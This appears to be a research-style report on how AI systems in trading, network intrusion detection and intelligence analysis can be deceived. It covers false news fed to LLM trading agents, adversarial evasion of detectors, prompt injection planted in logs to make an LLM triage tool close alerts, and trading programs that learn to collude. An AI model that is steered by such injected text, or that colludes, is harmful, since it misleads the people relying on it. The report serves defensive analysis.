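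Cases involving language models are smaller and less clear. The best known is a trading agent that lost 55.5 ether in March 2025. Its maintainer said the attacker had got into the agent's control dashboard and queued fraudulent prompts there, which is closer to using a stolen password than to fooling the agent with false news. There seems to be no public case yet of a false story moving a market price through language-model agents.

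### How one false story becomes many orders

Thousands of AI trading agents may read the same public feeds through the same few models, with similar instructions. Human traders disagree about a doubtful headline, so some will buy from those who want to sell. Wang and Saxena expect much less disagreement among agents, so a post that fools one could fool a large share of them within seconds.

In their simulation, each false item of good news led an agent to buy about $16,000 of stock, or roughly 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. If 10,000 such agents reacted in the same way, they would place orders for

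$$10{,}000 \times \$16{,}000 = \$160 \text{ million}$$

Whether that is a lot depends on the stock, so the table compares the amount with three round figures for daily turnover, the value of the shares traded in a day. A normal US trading day lasts 390 minutes.

| Daily turnover of the stock | $160 million as a share of it | Ordinary trading time needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion (a few giant companies) | 1.6% | 6 minutes |
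| $1 billion | 16% | about 1 hour |
| $100 million | 160% | more than 1.5 days |

The orders would probably cause a brief jump in the price of a giant company's shares, but they could overwhelm the market for a smaller company's shares if they all arrived in the same minute.

The total would be smaller because not every agent would fall for the story. At the 60% success rate Wang and Saxena measured for unlabelled headlines, the orders would come to $96 million. A false report about one company changed the agent's decisions on other companies only 7% of the time, so the damage would mostly stay in one stock unless the lie concerned the whole economy or a war. The biggest unknown is the number of agents, which Wang and Saxena leave as *N*. The 10,000 used here is only an illustration.

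In the simulation, the agent decided after the market closed and traded when it next opened. If 10,000 agents did the same, their orders would all arrive together at the opening, but the company would have had all night to deny the story. The company would have far less time if the agents checked the news every minute.

Wang and Saxena also estimate how much someone could make by trading ahead of such orders. A single agent's order in a thinly traded stock would move the price enough to cost the agent $5 to $20, so they put the possible profit at roughly $10 per agent, or $100,000 for 10,000 agents. This estimate treats each agent as if it traded alone. In the standard model they borrow, a price moves in proportion to the total net order. If one agent loses $10, ten agents buying together would each lose about $100, for a total of $1,000 instead of $100. The model doesn't hold for thousands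 of agents, because other traders would start selling to them long before orders reached that size. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that costs rise faster than the number of agents when orders cluster, and they did not simulate any effect on prices.

### Whether different models make the same mistake

If agents built on different models made different mistakes, the mistakes would tend to cancel out. Ross and colleagues, at MIT and Harvard, tested how far this happens. They split each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for a single agent, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders, then for *N* agents the variance of the average remainder is

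$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not. The researchers gave seven language models 64 made-up trading situations and found that the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010, however many models were added. With 100 agents, the variance would therefore be about 0.0101, roughly fifty times the 0.0002 expected if the agents were independent.

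The correlation was higher between more capable models, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. If this is right, spreading trading across several AI companies would offer little protection. The evidence is limited, though, because the 21 pairs of models in the analysis come from only seven models and so are not independent. The remainder can also include sensible responses as well as errors. The situations included recent price trends and analysts' views, and two models that both responded sensibly to an analyst's view would count as correlated. More capable models may be more correlated because they read the same prompt more consistently.

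The second part of the study put agents into a simulated market with a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 for the last third. The other participants were a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. As language-model agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model. Agents that behave alike can therefore make a market steadier, as long as the information they act on is true.

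The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap now grew as the agents' share of the market rose, reaching five to seven times its baseline when they made up the whole market. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction with neutral commentary, but with the false commentary the share that did so fell to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

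This is the best available demonstration that false information given to many traders can move a market price, but the conditions were about as favourable to that outcome as they could be. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and no agent could check it against another source. It also combined false information with instructions to trade on the lower estimate. A real market would include people and firms who had not read the commentary and could profit by buying what the agents were selling too cheaply.

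*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents relied mostly on their own information and herded less than human subjects, where herding means copying other traders against one's own information. This result gives little reassurance about false reports that reach many agents at once, because agents that ignore each other will still place the same order if they all read the same false report. The survey found no study that had measured herding among agents trading real money. Standard measures exist, but applying them would require records from many firms at once.

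### Manipulators that learn

Economists have studied well-funded speculators who mislead others through prices instead of text. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and their co-author Yan Ji start from a finding in their 2025 paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In its simulations, trading programs that learn by trial and error earned profits like a cartel's without any agreement or communication between them.

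They reached this result in two ways, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity" in slides for a European Central Bank conference. In the first, the programs learn strategies triggered by price movements. In the second, which occurs when prices are very noisy, a learning bias makes them give up too early on strategies that would have undercut the others. Either way, prices carry less information and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

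The team's newer work lets the programs plan, taking into account how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented this work to a wider audience in October. According to the abstract published in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the model has three kinds of trader: a small number of informed speculators; positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall; and arbitrageurs, who try to correct wrong prices but face limits on how much they can trade.

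Suppose, for example, that a share is worth $100. The speculators all buy, and the price rises to $105. The trend-followers buy because the price is rising, which pushes it to $112. The arbitrageurs know that this is too high but have too little capital to stop it. The speculators then sell together to the trend-followers at a profit. The price drops, the trend-followers sell as well, and the price may fall below $100 before it settles. In the simulations, the programs learned to create such bubbles and crashes without anyone telling them to.

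The speculators make no false statements and place no orders they mean to cancel, so neither a fact-checker nor a spoofing detector would catch the scheme. It does depend on the assumption that there are only a few speculators. With many competing, each would be tempted to sell a little before the others, and coordination would be harder to keep up. The scheme also needs enough trend-followers to exploit. Retail trading agents could add to their number if they follow price trends, as Wang and Saxena's agent did.

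*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with the decades-old idea that informed traders may feed a trend instead of correcting it. The paper derives a version of this idea for learning programs that trade against an automated market maker, a formula that sets prices on many cryptocurrency exchanges. It also calculates a threshold at which market makers withdraw. They return only after conditions have improved well beyond that threshold, an effect called hysteresis.

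A manipulator can also combine trading with posting on social media. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* mentions a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that wrote posts. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead another program that traded on public mood, and increased its profit by about 50%. This simulation is closer than the Wharton model to the threat in Wang and Saxena's experiment, but it adds an attacker who can profit from the deception.

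*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of trading program on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. The researchers trained a cautious arbitrageur, a herd-follower with a bonus for following recent trends, and a "manipulator" with a bonus for trading often. The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while the manipulators had the fewest but longest. The researchers suggest that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour rather than volatility in general, because the arbitrageurs had the most volatile returns but not the longest periods of stress.

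The study offers limited evidence about markets because each program traded alone on historical prices, which its orders could not affect. The manipulator therefore had no other traders to deceive. "Stress" meant an hour in which the program's own strategy lost more than 2%, whatever was happening in the wider market. The findings come from a single training run for each set-up and from inspecting graphs by eye, and two of the arbitrageurs learned not to trade. Aldridge and colleagues call the results motivating evidence and propose a simulator in which all three types of program trade together as the next step.

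### What officials have said

A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse.

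Breeden went further in a speech to central bankers in Portugal at the end of June. The published text, *Agents of change* (2026), opens by explaining the urgency: the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and Breeden thought the pace might have quickened again. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the main warning about markets, that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. The Next Web (2026) points out that the concern was with agents that pursue goals under little supervision, not the trading algorithms that markets have used for years. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill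 switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) covers the proposed remedy.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed two ways in which firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability. According to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons, Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, but named herding as a risk to watch. By November 2026 Hall sounded more worried. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his view that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. These risks closely match the Wharton results.

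These warnings are mostly about agents that behave alike by accident or learn to collude. An attacker who deliberately deceived the agents could also set off the same chain of events, and could choose when to do it.

In the United States, the questions have centred on ordinary customers. On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions to the chairman of the SEC, which regulates stockbrokers. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), they asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules could apply to them at all. They also raised the risk that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades. One of their main concerns was how brokers describe these products. Robinhood, for example, treats the agents customers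 connect as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and its customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades.

### How far trading agents are in use

Retail brokers launched AI trading products in quick succession in 2026. Finder lists Public's agents in March, Robinhood's share-trading service in May, and products from Coinbase and SoFi in June. The launch dates don't show how many customers let an agent trade, or with how much money, which are the figures most needed for the $160 million example.

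Professional firms are more cautious. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives results from an October survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority:

| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
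| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial services in general, so it counts agents that answer customers' questions as well as those that trade. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a lower overall figure from a Cambridge survey, in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, and adds that many of the uses were in lower-risk areas. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee similarly judged in November that firms still made limited use of agents in functions important to the whole financial system. To study what might happen if that changes, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

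In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their view fits the survey. That view applies only to agents that decide for themselves what to trade. Professional firms have long used automated price forecasts, which false orders can mislead.

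For now, firms with enough money to move a market seldom let language models trade freely. Some retail customers do, but their accounts are much smaller. A false story is therefore more likely to cause trouble in a small company's shares or a minor cryptocurrency than in the S&P 500. This could change quickly, since Robinhood's service did not exist before May.

### Trading halts and position limits

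Stock exchanges already pause trading when prices move sharply, a defence that works even if nobody has detected the deception. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Separate rules pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at a limit, which for large companies is usually 5% above or below its recent average. A pause gives the victim of a hoax time to deny it and buyers time to return, as they did after the five-second stop in 2010.

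Halts don't always help, however. The 2013 tweet moved the S&P 500 by less than 1%, far below today's threshold for a halt, and an attacker who traded ahead of such a move could still make money. A pause also helps only if traders learn something during it. An agent that reads the same uncorrected story when trading resumes may well place the same order again. Halts can even make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China suspended its market-wide halts within a week of introducing them, after they had closed the market early on two days.

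Aldridge and colleagues note that cryptocurrency exchanges largely lack such rules. Their data include a market-wide crash on 10 October 2025, when the three currencies they studied lost 15%, 25% and 32% in one hour, the worst hour for all three in nearly two years. On a US stock exchange, losses of that size would have set off repeated pauses. Agents that hold cryptocurrency would therefore have less protection from a false story than agents that hold shares.

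Position limits work before an order reaches the market. Wang and Saxena propose, but did not test, a cap on how far a single unverified news item can change an agent's holdings. With a cap of 10% of its buying power, each agent in the earlier example could buy $2,000 of stock instead of $16,000, and the 10,000 agents together would buy $20 million instead of $160 million. The cap would also limit the response to a true report, so some owners might switch it off. A broker could apply the cap to every customer, even if it does not supervise their agents, because the orders pass through its systems.

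## Experiments on intrusion detection systems

An intrusion detection system, like a trading program, takes part of its input from outsiders. Most detectors only raise alerts, which staff then have to read. The number of alerts staff can read therefore limits how sensitive a detector can be, which helps intruders even if they don't try to deceive it.

### Why most alerts are false

False alarms are mainly a problem for anomaly-based detection, because much of the unusual traffic on a large network is harmless, such as traffic from a new backup program or an employee working at night. Encryption has made packet contents harder to inspect. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason many detectors now work from summaries of each flow.

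Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Connections | Number | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If *b* is the malicious share of traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

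$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Because *b* is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one real alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alerts.

At five minutes each, 10,098 alerts would take about 840 hours to check, or a day's work for 105 people. Operators therefore raise the threshold, so that the system flags only more suspicious traffic. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 80%. The staff now get 80 real alerts and about 100 false ones a day, which a small team can handle. But 20 malicious connections a day get through without any disguise, and intruders who do disguise their attacks don't need to disguise them as much.

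### What an intruder can change in a flow record

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measurements in a flow record into those an attacker can change directly, those that change as a result, and those the attacker cannot change. The table applies this to an invented connection in which the intruder adds two small packets and lengthens the connection from two seconds to three.

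| Measurement | Before | After | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Intruder |
| Packets sent | 10 | 12 | Intruder |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 5,200 | Intruder |
| Packets returned | 8 | 8 | Server under attack |
| Bytes returned | 12,000 | 12,000 | Server under attack |
| Total packets | 18 | 20 | Sum of the two directions |
| Total bytes | 17,000 | 17,200 | Sum of the two directions |
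| Packets per second | 9 | 6.7 | Total packets and duration |

A feature-space attack edits these numbers directly. It might set the duration to three seconds and leave the rate at nine packets per second, which would require 27 packets when the record has only 20. No real traffic could produce that record. In problem space, the intruder can only delay, add or pad packets, and the measurements change as a result. The server may also reply to the extra packets, which would change the server's rows in the table. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that such side effects can make the traffic look more or less suspicious.

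The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. A flood of requests won't overwhelm a server if the attacker slows it to an ordinary rate. Changing the text of a malicious database command may make it produce only a harmless error, and the receiving computer discards packets whose headers give the wrong length.

### What a realistic attacker knows

Before leading the work that argued real attackers don't compute gradients, Apruzzese made a similar case about network defence in a 2021 paper. It describes an attacker by five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to change either real traffic or only the numbers computed from it. In the most realistic case, an intruder already controls one machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden. They can change real traffic and guess some of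 the features, but they get no feedback and have no access to the training data.

Feedback is hard to get because alerts go to the security staff. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions:

- The detector blocks traffic automatically, so the intruder can see which connections fail. The intruder still has to know that the detector caused the failure.
- The intruder gains access to the detector's logs or control screen. By then, there may be easier ways to defeat it than an adversarial example.
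- The organisation uses a commercial product that the intruder can also buy and test privately. The copy may have different settings, and the intruder has to imitate the target's network.

Apruzzese and colleagues also rate several published attacks for realism. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attack altered real traffic using only partial knowledge of the features and no feedback, and it cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. An attack by Wu and others used a few dozen queries and evaded detectors of hijacked computers in almost 80% of cases. A poisoning attack by Li and others lowered accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but the attacker could read the entire training set and add to it, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider unrealistic. These attacks had different targets and data, so the figures don't measure how much each capability helps an attacker. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's result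 is still important because it shows a sizeable loss of detection under assumptions that an ordinary intruder could meet.

### Attacks on the numbers alone

Many experiments still take place entirely in feature space. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked two neural networks and a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. All three were built on a dataset of 1.2 million flows from a network of connected devices, with a fifth of the flows held back for testing. The researchers had full knowledge of the neural networks. The random forest has no gradient to follow, so they attacked it with examples built on one of the neural networks.

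The table shows the models' accuracy. A "small" change moved each input by at most 0.01 standard deviations, and a "large" one by at most 0.1.

| Model | No attack | Small change, one step | Small change, 40 steps | Large change, 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network labelled "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

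Raj and colleagues conclude that high ordinary accuracy can be misleading, and they recommend convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across their input. The recommendation is less well supported than the conclusion about accuracy. Their "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers with no filters, so its results aren't evidence about convolutional networks, and its advantage disappears under the strongest attack.

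The random forest's accuracy may also have fallen so far partly because its inputs include each flow's identifier and time. If a laboratory runs each attack in its own time slot, a model can score almost perfectly by learning when each attack ran, and a tiny change to the time could then make it misclassify traffic. The forest's 26.8% accuracy is close to the 26.9% that a detector would get by calling everything harmless, since 26.9% of the test set was harmless traffic. Raj and colleagues themselves say that attacks of this kind produce broken packets.

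*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested a wider range of models, again in feature space. The study used eight methods to build adversarial examples on one neural network, then tested those examples on 15 detectors, including that network. On average, the share of attacks detected fell from 87% to 67%.

The 67% understates the damage because it covers a mixture of altered and unaltered attacks. The published counts imply that the average detector caught only about 44% of the altered ones. That fits the average attack success rate of 56% given in one part of the paper, but not the 41% given in another. The same arithmetic gives the last two columns of this table for three of the detectors.

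| Detector | Unaltered attacks caught | False alarms on harmless traffic | Altered attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 97% | Under 1% | About 29% |
| Small neural network | 91% | About 1% | About 68% |
| LightGBM | 98% | About 6% | About 75% |

LightGBM also combines many decision trees but did far better than the random forest, so the weakness that Raj and colleagues found does not extend to all tree-based models. However, LightGBM would raise about 60,000 false alarms a day on the network with a million connections, and part of its robustness may come from raising alerts more readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small neural network did nearly as well with far fewer false alarms. An operator who compares detectors on robustness alone could choose one that raises too many false alarms to be usable.

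Alatawi also trained a group of LightGBM models on altered traffic, which cut the average attack success rate to 3%, but the training data included examples from all eight attack methods. A separate model correctly identified the method behind an altered example 97% of the time, so the alterations evidently left recognisable traces. An intruder who used another method, or had to work with real packets, might leave different traces.

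### Attacks that must work as traffic

A March 2026 study by Debicha and colleagues comes closer to an intruder's situation. Their attacker never queries the real detector, but builds a substitute and alters only the duration, packets sent and bytes sent of each malicious flow. The attacker moves these values in small steps towards the average for harmless traffic, keeps related measurements consistent, and stops when the substitute classifies the flow as harmless.

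Across two datasets of traffic from connected devices, the four types of detector normally scored above 90%, but their average detection rates against the altered traffic ranged from 49% to 64%. Some kinds of attack became much harder to spot, including backdoor traffic, which gives an intruder a hidden way back in. Its detection rate fell from over 90% to under 10% on every model. The changes to the traffic were small, typically lengthening or shortening a flow by about a second or less.

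The attacker's knowledge is less realistic than the small changes suggest. Debicha and colleagues gave half of each dataset to the attacker and the other half to the defender, so the attacker practised on the same devices, attacks and 13 measurements. A real outsider who tried to copy a company's network would get a much less exact match. The researchers also altered flow records and did not report sending the resulting packets through a network to see whether the attacks still worked.

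The defence places a filter in front of the detector and raises average detection to between 60% and 74%, depending on the model and the method of combining evidence. But when a decision tree faces examples built using a random forest, one version of the filter lowers detection from 50% to 39%.

In *DeepRed*, presented at a security conference in August 2025, Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues built software for controlling a compromised computer from outside the network, as intruders do to run commands and steal files. The software altered its own packets while keeping the connection working. The researchers assumed no knowledge of the target's features, training data or model. They built a substitute model, searched in feature space for changes that would help evade detection, then made those changes in the traffic by padding or adding packets. The targets included two recent research detectors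 as well as standard models.

Detection rates fell by up to 20%, much less than in the feature-space experiments. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect a smaller effect when the traffic has to keep working and the attacker knows less. An attacker also needs a system similar to the target to learn from. The researchers suggest buying a similar product or subscribing to one online, but this would cost money and the product might not match the target.

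A modest fall in the detection rate may not be enough for an intruder who has to stay in contact for weeks. If a detector caught each connection 75% of the time, and each outcome were independent, the chance of five connections all going unnoticed would be 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. But a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the intruder's chances are better than that. An alert also does the defender little good if nobody reads it because it is one of 10,000.

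### Industrial control systems

*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) found that machine-learning detectors for industrial networks, which connect machines such as pumps and robots, did not generalise well enough to catch unknown attacks. An intruder with a new attack might therefore not need an adversarial example, even though these networks seem well suited to anomaly detection because their devices repeat similar exchanges all day.

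Attackers in this setting may also control some of the sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) shows that an attacker can hide a range of real physical attacks by replacing some sensor readings with false ones. Fooling the detector can be trivial if the attacker controls most of the readings, so the study limits how many the attacker may change.

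*FEVA-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for industrial detectors, compares two kinds of black-box attack. One repeatedly queries the detector and changes related readings together so that they remain physically plausible. The other creates adversarial examples using a substitute model and then tries them on the detector. The query-based attack was consistently more effective. That result is useful to an engineer testing a detector before installation, but an intruder would usually lack the feedback that querying requires.

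### The case that evasion remains impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy organise their argument as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions needed to reach it. Some conditions are alternatives, and others must all hold at once. One branch covers attacks on the feature list, which an outsider can't normally reach. The other covers attacks on packets, where the intruder must keep the connection working, keep the attack harmful, deal with side effects and know enough about the features to choose useful changes. Requirements like these add up. If an attack depended on four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, it would succeed about 6% of the time.

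Their review found three approaches that might work in practice. Each has a drawback:

- An intruder can add random padding without knowing anything about the detector. The results are inconsistent, and the padding can make an attack easier to detect.
- An intruder can try to infer the detector's reactions from signs such as response times. These also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting enough of them means staying in the network longer and risking discovery.
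- An intruder can train a substitute on similar data. The example they examined, an earlier attack by Debicha's team, assumed access to half of the target's training data. The 2026 study divides its data in much the same way.

The paper is more cautious than its title, which says that evasion attacks "remain impractical". It says these three approaches could still be lethal, and objects mainly to research that assumes attackers have generous access and then recommends expensive defences against them.

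The paper also includes an experiment on timing. Many detectors retrain regularly because networks change, so an attacker's knowledge may be out of date by the time the attack is ready. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on a public dataset from 2018 and updated them daily. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model and direct access to the features, then tested the resulting attacks on that day and the next two. The table shows results for an attack using projected gradient descent.

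| Detector and measure | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network, accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary neural network, share of attacks caught | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |

(A support vector machine is a simpler model that separates classes with a boundary, here a flat one.)

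The recovery is large, even though none of the retraining data contained adversarial examples. But the ordinary network still missed about 14% of attacks two days later, although it had missed none before. It also did slightly worse on the second day than on the first, so the protection does not necessarily grow with each update.

The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising. Adversarial examples often transfer between quite different models, so one would expect them to work on an updated version of the same model. The dataset may have helped because it contains different attacks on different days, so each update may have changed the model more than an ordinary day's traffic would. A test over several months of real traffic, with an attacker who also updates the substitute model, would be more convincing.

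### Objections to the case

Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attack needed no feedback and still let about 30% of malicious traffic through. Retraining probably does little against random padding, as elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge, because the padding doesn't depend on the model's gradients. Intruders with many hijacked machines could also accept a low success rate, although each failed attempt might alert the defender.

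Retraining may also let an intruder poison the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as indirect write access to the training data, because traffic from a compromised machine may end up in the next training set. They doubt the attack is practical, since the intruder can't tell which traffic the defender will use. That is a good objection to precise poisoning, but a cruder attack requires less knowledge. If a detector learns from recent traffic that raised no alert, an attack it misses can enter its training data as an example of normal traffic.

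The daily retraining experiment could not show this effect because the attacks in its data were correctly labelled. Real networks seldom have such labels for recent traffic. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping an older, checked set of traffic and testing each new model on it before use. This test should show whether the detector has started to accept old attacks, though it will not reveal a weakness to an entirely new one.

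On this evidence, an intruder with ordinary skills probably cannot reproduce the collapses in detection seen in feature-space experiments. Smaller losses look achievable, and they matter most where operators have already made the detector less sensitive to limit false alarms.

### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can also be used to triage 10,000 alerts. It can read each alert with the surrounding logs, look for an innocent explanation, and either close the alert or pass it to an analyst. But this again exposes the system to text written by an attacker, a problem that flow measurements largely avoid.

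Logs are full of text supplied by outsiders. When someone tries to log in, the log may record whatever name they typed. A web server's log records the address a visitor requested and the software name sent with the request. Defenders have to keep these details as evidence. Attackers have exploited logged text before. In December 2021, a flaw in the logging program Log4j let them run code on many servers by getting the servers to log specially written text.

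The text does not need to exploit a programming error to manipulate a language model. An attacker might use prompt injection to tell the model to close the alert, much as some malicious programs now carry messages for AI scanners. The attacker might instead use information injection to describe the activity as an approved security test. Information injection suits triage particularly well because most alerts have a harmless explanation.

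The experiments on trading agents produced conflicting results about which of the two approaches works better. They also don't give a success rate for alert triage, where the model may be able to check a claim against other logs.

An intruder usually can't see whether the model closed an alert, and this lack of feedback helps the defender here too. But the intruder may be able to practise on a much better substitute, because many companies build tools on the same few commercial language models, which anyone can use for a small fee. The intruder would still have to guess the tool's instructions and what other evidence it receives.

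Accuracy is a poor measure of such a tool. In the example with 10,098 alerts, a model that closed every one would be right 99% of the time but miss every intrusion. Developers need to measure the share of alerts from real intrusions that the model passes on, with and without misleading text in the logs.

Some precautions do not depend on recognising the misleading text. The tool can check a claim about an approved test against a calendar that only the security team can edit. The operator can also bar the tool from closing an alert solely because of text from the suspected machine. Alternatively, the operator could let the model reorder alerts but not close any, though analysts would then still have every alert to review.

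Analysts can also recheck a random sample of closed alerts. A 2% sample, about 200 alerts a day on the example network, has only a 2% chance of including any particular mistake. But if an intruder triggered 50 alerts and the model wrongly closed them all, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

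## What is known about deceiving intelligence-analysis systems

A tool that sorts intelligence reports does much the same job as one that sorts security alerts. Both process more material than people could read, some of it written by an opponent, and both affect what a person sees next. There is much less public evidence about intelligence tools, because most direct evidence is secret, agencies do not publish their models' error rates, and the victim of a successful deception may never find out. The case that these tools can be deceived therefore rests on experiments with similar systems.

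The nearest thing to a public incident of deception is a break-in. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* relays a news report that hackers attacked an unclassified system that US analysts use to study public information. Officials reportedly said the attack did not affect classified systems, but the public does not know who the hackers were or what, if anything, they took. There is no sign that they tried to mislead analysts, although an intruder with enough access could alter the material analysts read.

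### What agencies use AI for

Public documents describe image analysis in the most detail. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) studies satellite and aerial images. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its NGA Maven software finds objects in these images and directs analysts to unusual activity. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with help from such software. The satellite company Maxar (2025) also detects aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars for the agency, which uses the results to count these objects and spot trends. The agency now wants software to flag anomalies as well as known objects, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025).

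A related product, Maven Smart System, combines satellite intelligence with other data, including social media posts. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that 20 people using the two Maven tools performed as well as a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war.

Less is public about tools that analyse text. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was turning recorded phone calls into searchable text in the 2000s. In 2023 the CIA said it was building a chatbot to help analysts search and summarise public material. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research-funding body, has funded work on combining human and machine forecasts. It is unclear how much today's assessments depend on such tools, but agencies want to adopt them quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director as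 saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

### Hiding vehicles from overhead cameras

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a model miss an object or report one that isn't there. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, present some of the strongest results for patches seen from above. Their attacker had full knowledge of the target, an older detector called YOLOv3, and computed patterns to go on a car's roof or on the ground around it. Woo and Lee first pasted the patterns into aerial photographs. The table shows the detector's mean average precision, a standard score that rewards finding the cars and penalises false detections.

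| Pattern pasted into the photograph | Detector's score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.2% |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0% |
| Computed, on the roof | 6.0% |
| Random, around the car | 27.3% |
| Computed, around the car | 7.5% |

A random pattern on the car's roof lowered the score by 36 points, and a computed one lowered it by 50, so most of the drop in score came from covering part of the car. The computed pattern's advantage was clearer in the detector's confidence, which it reduced by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one.

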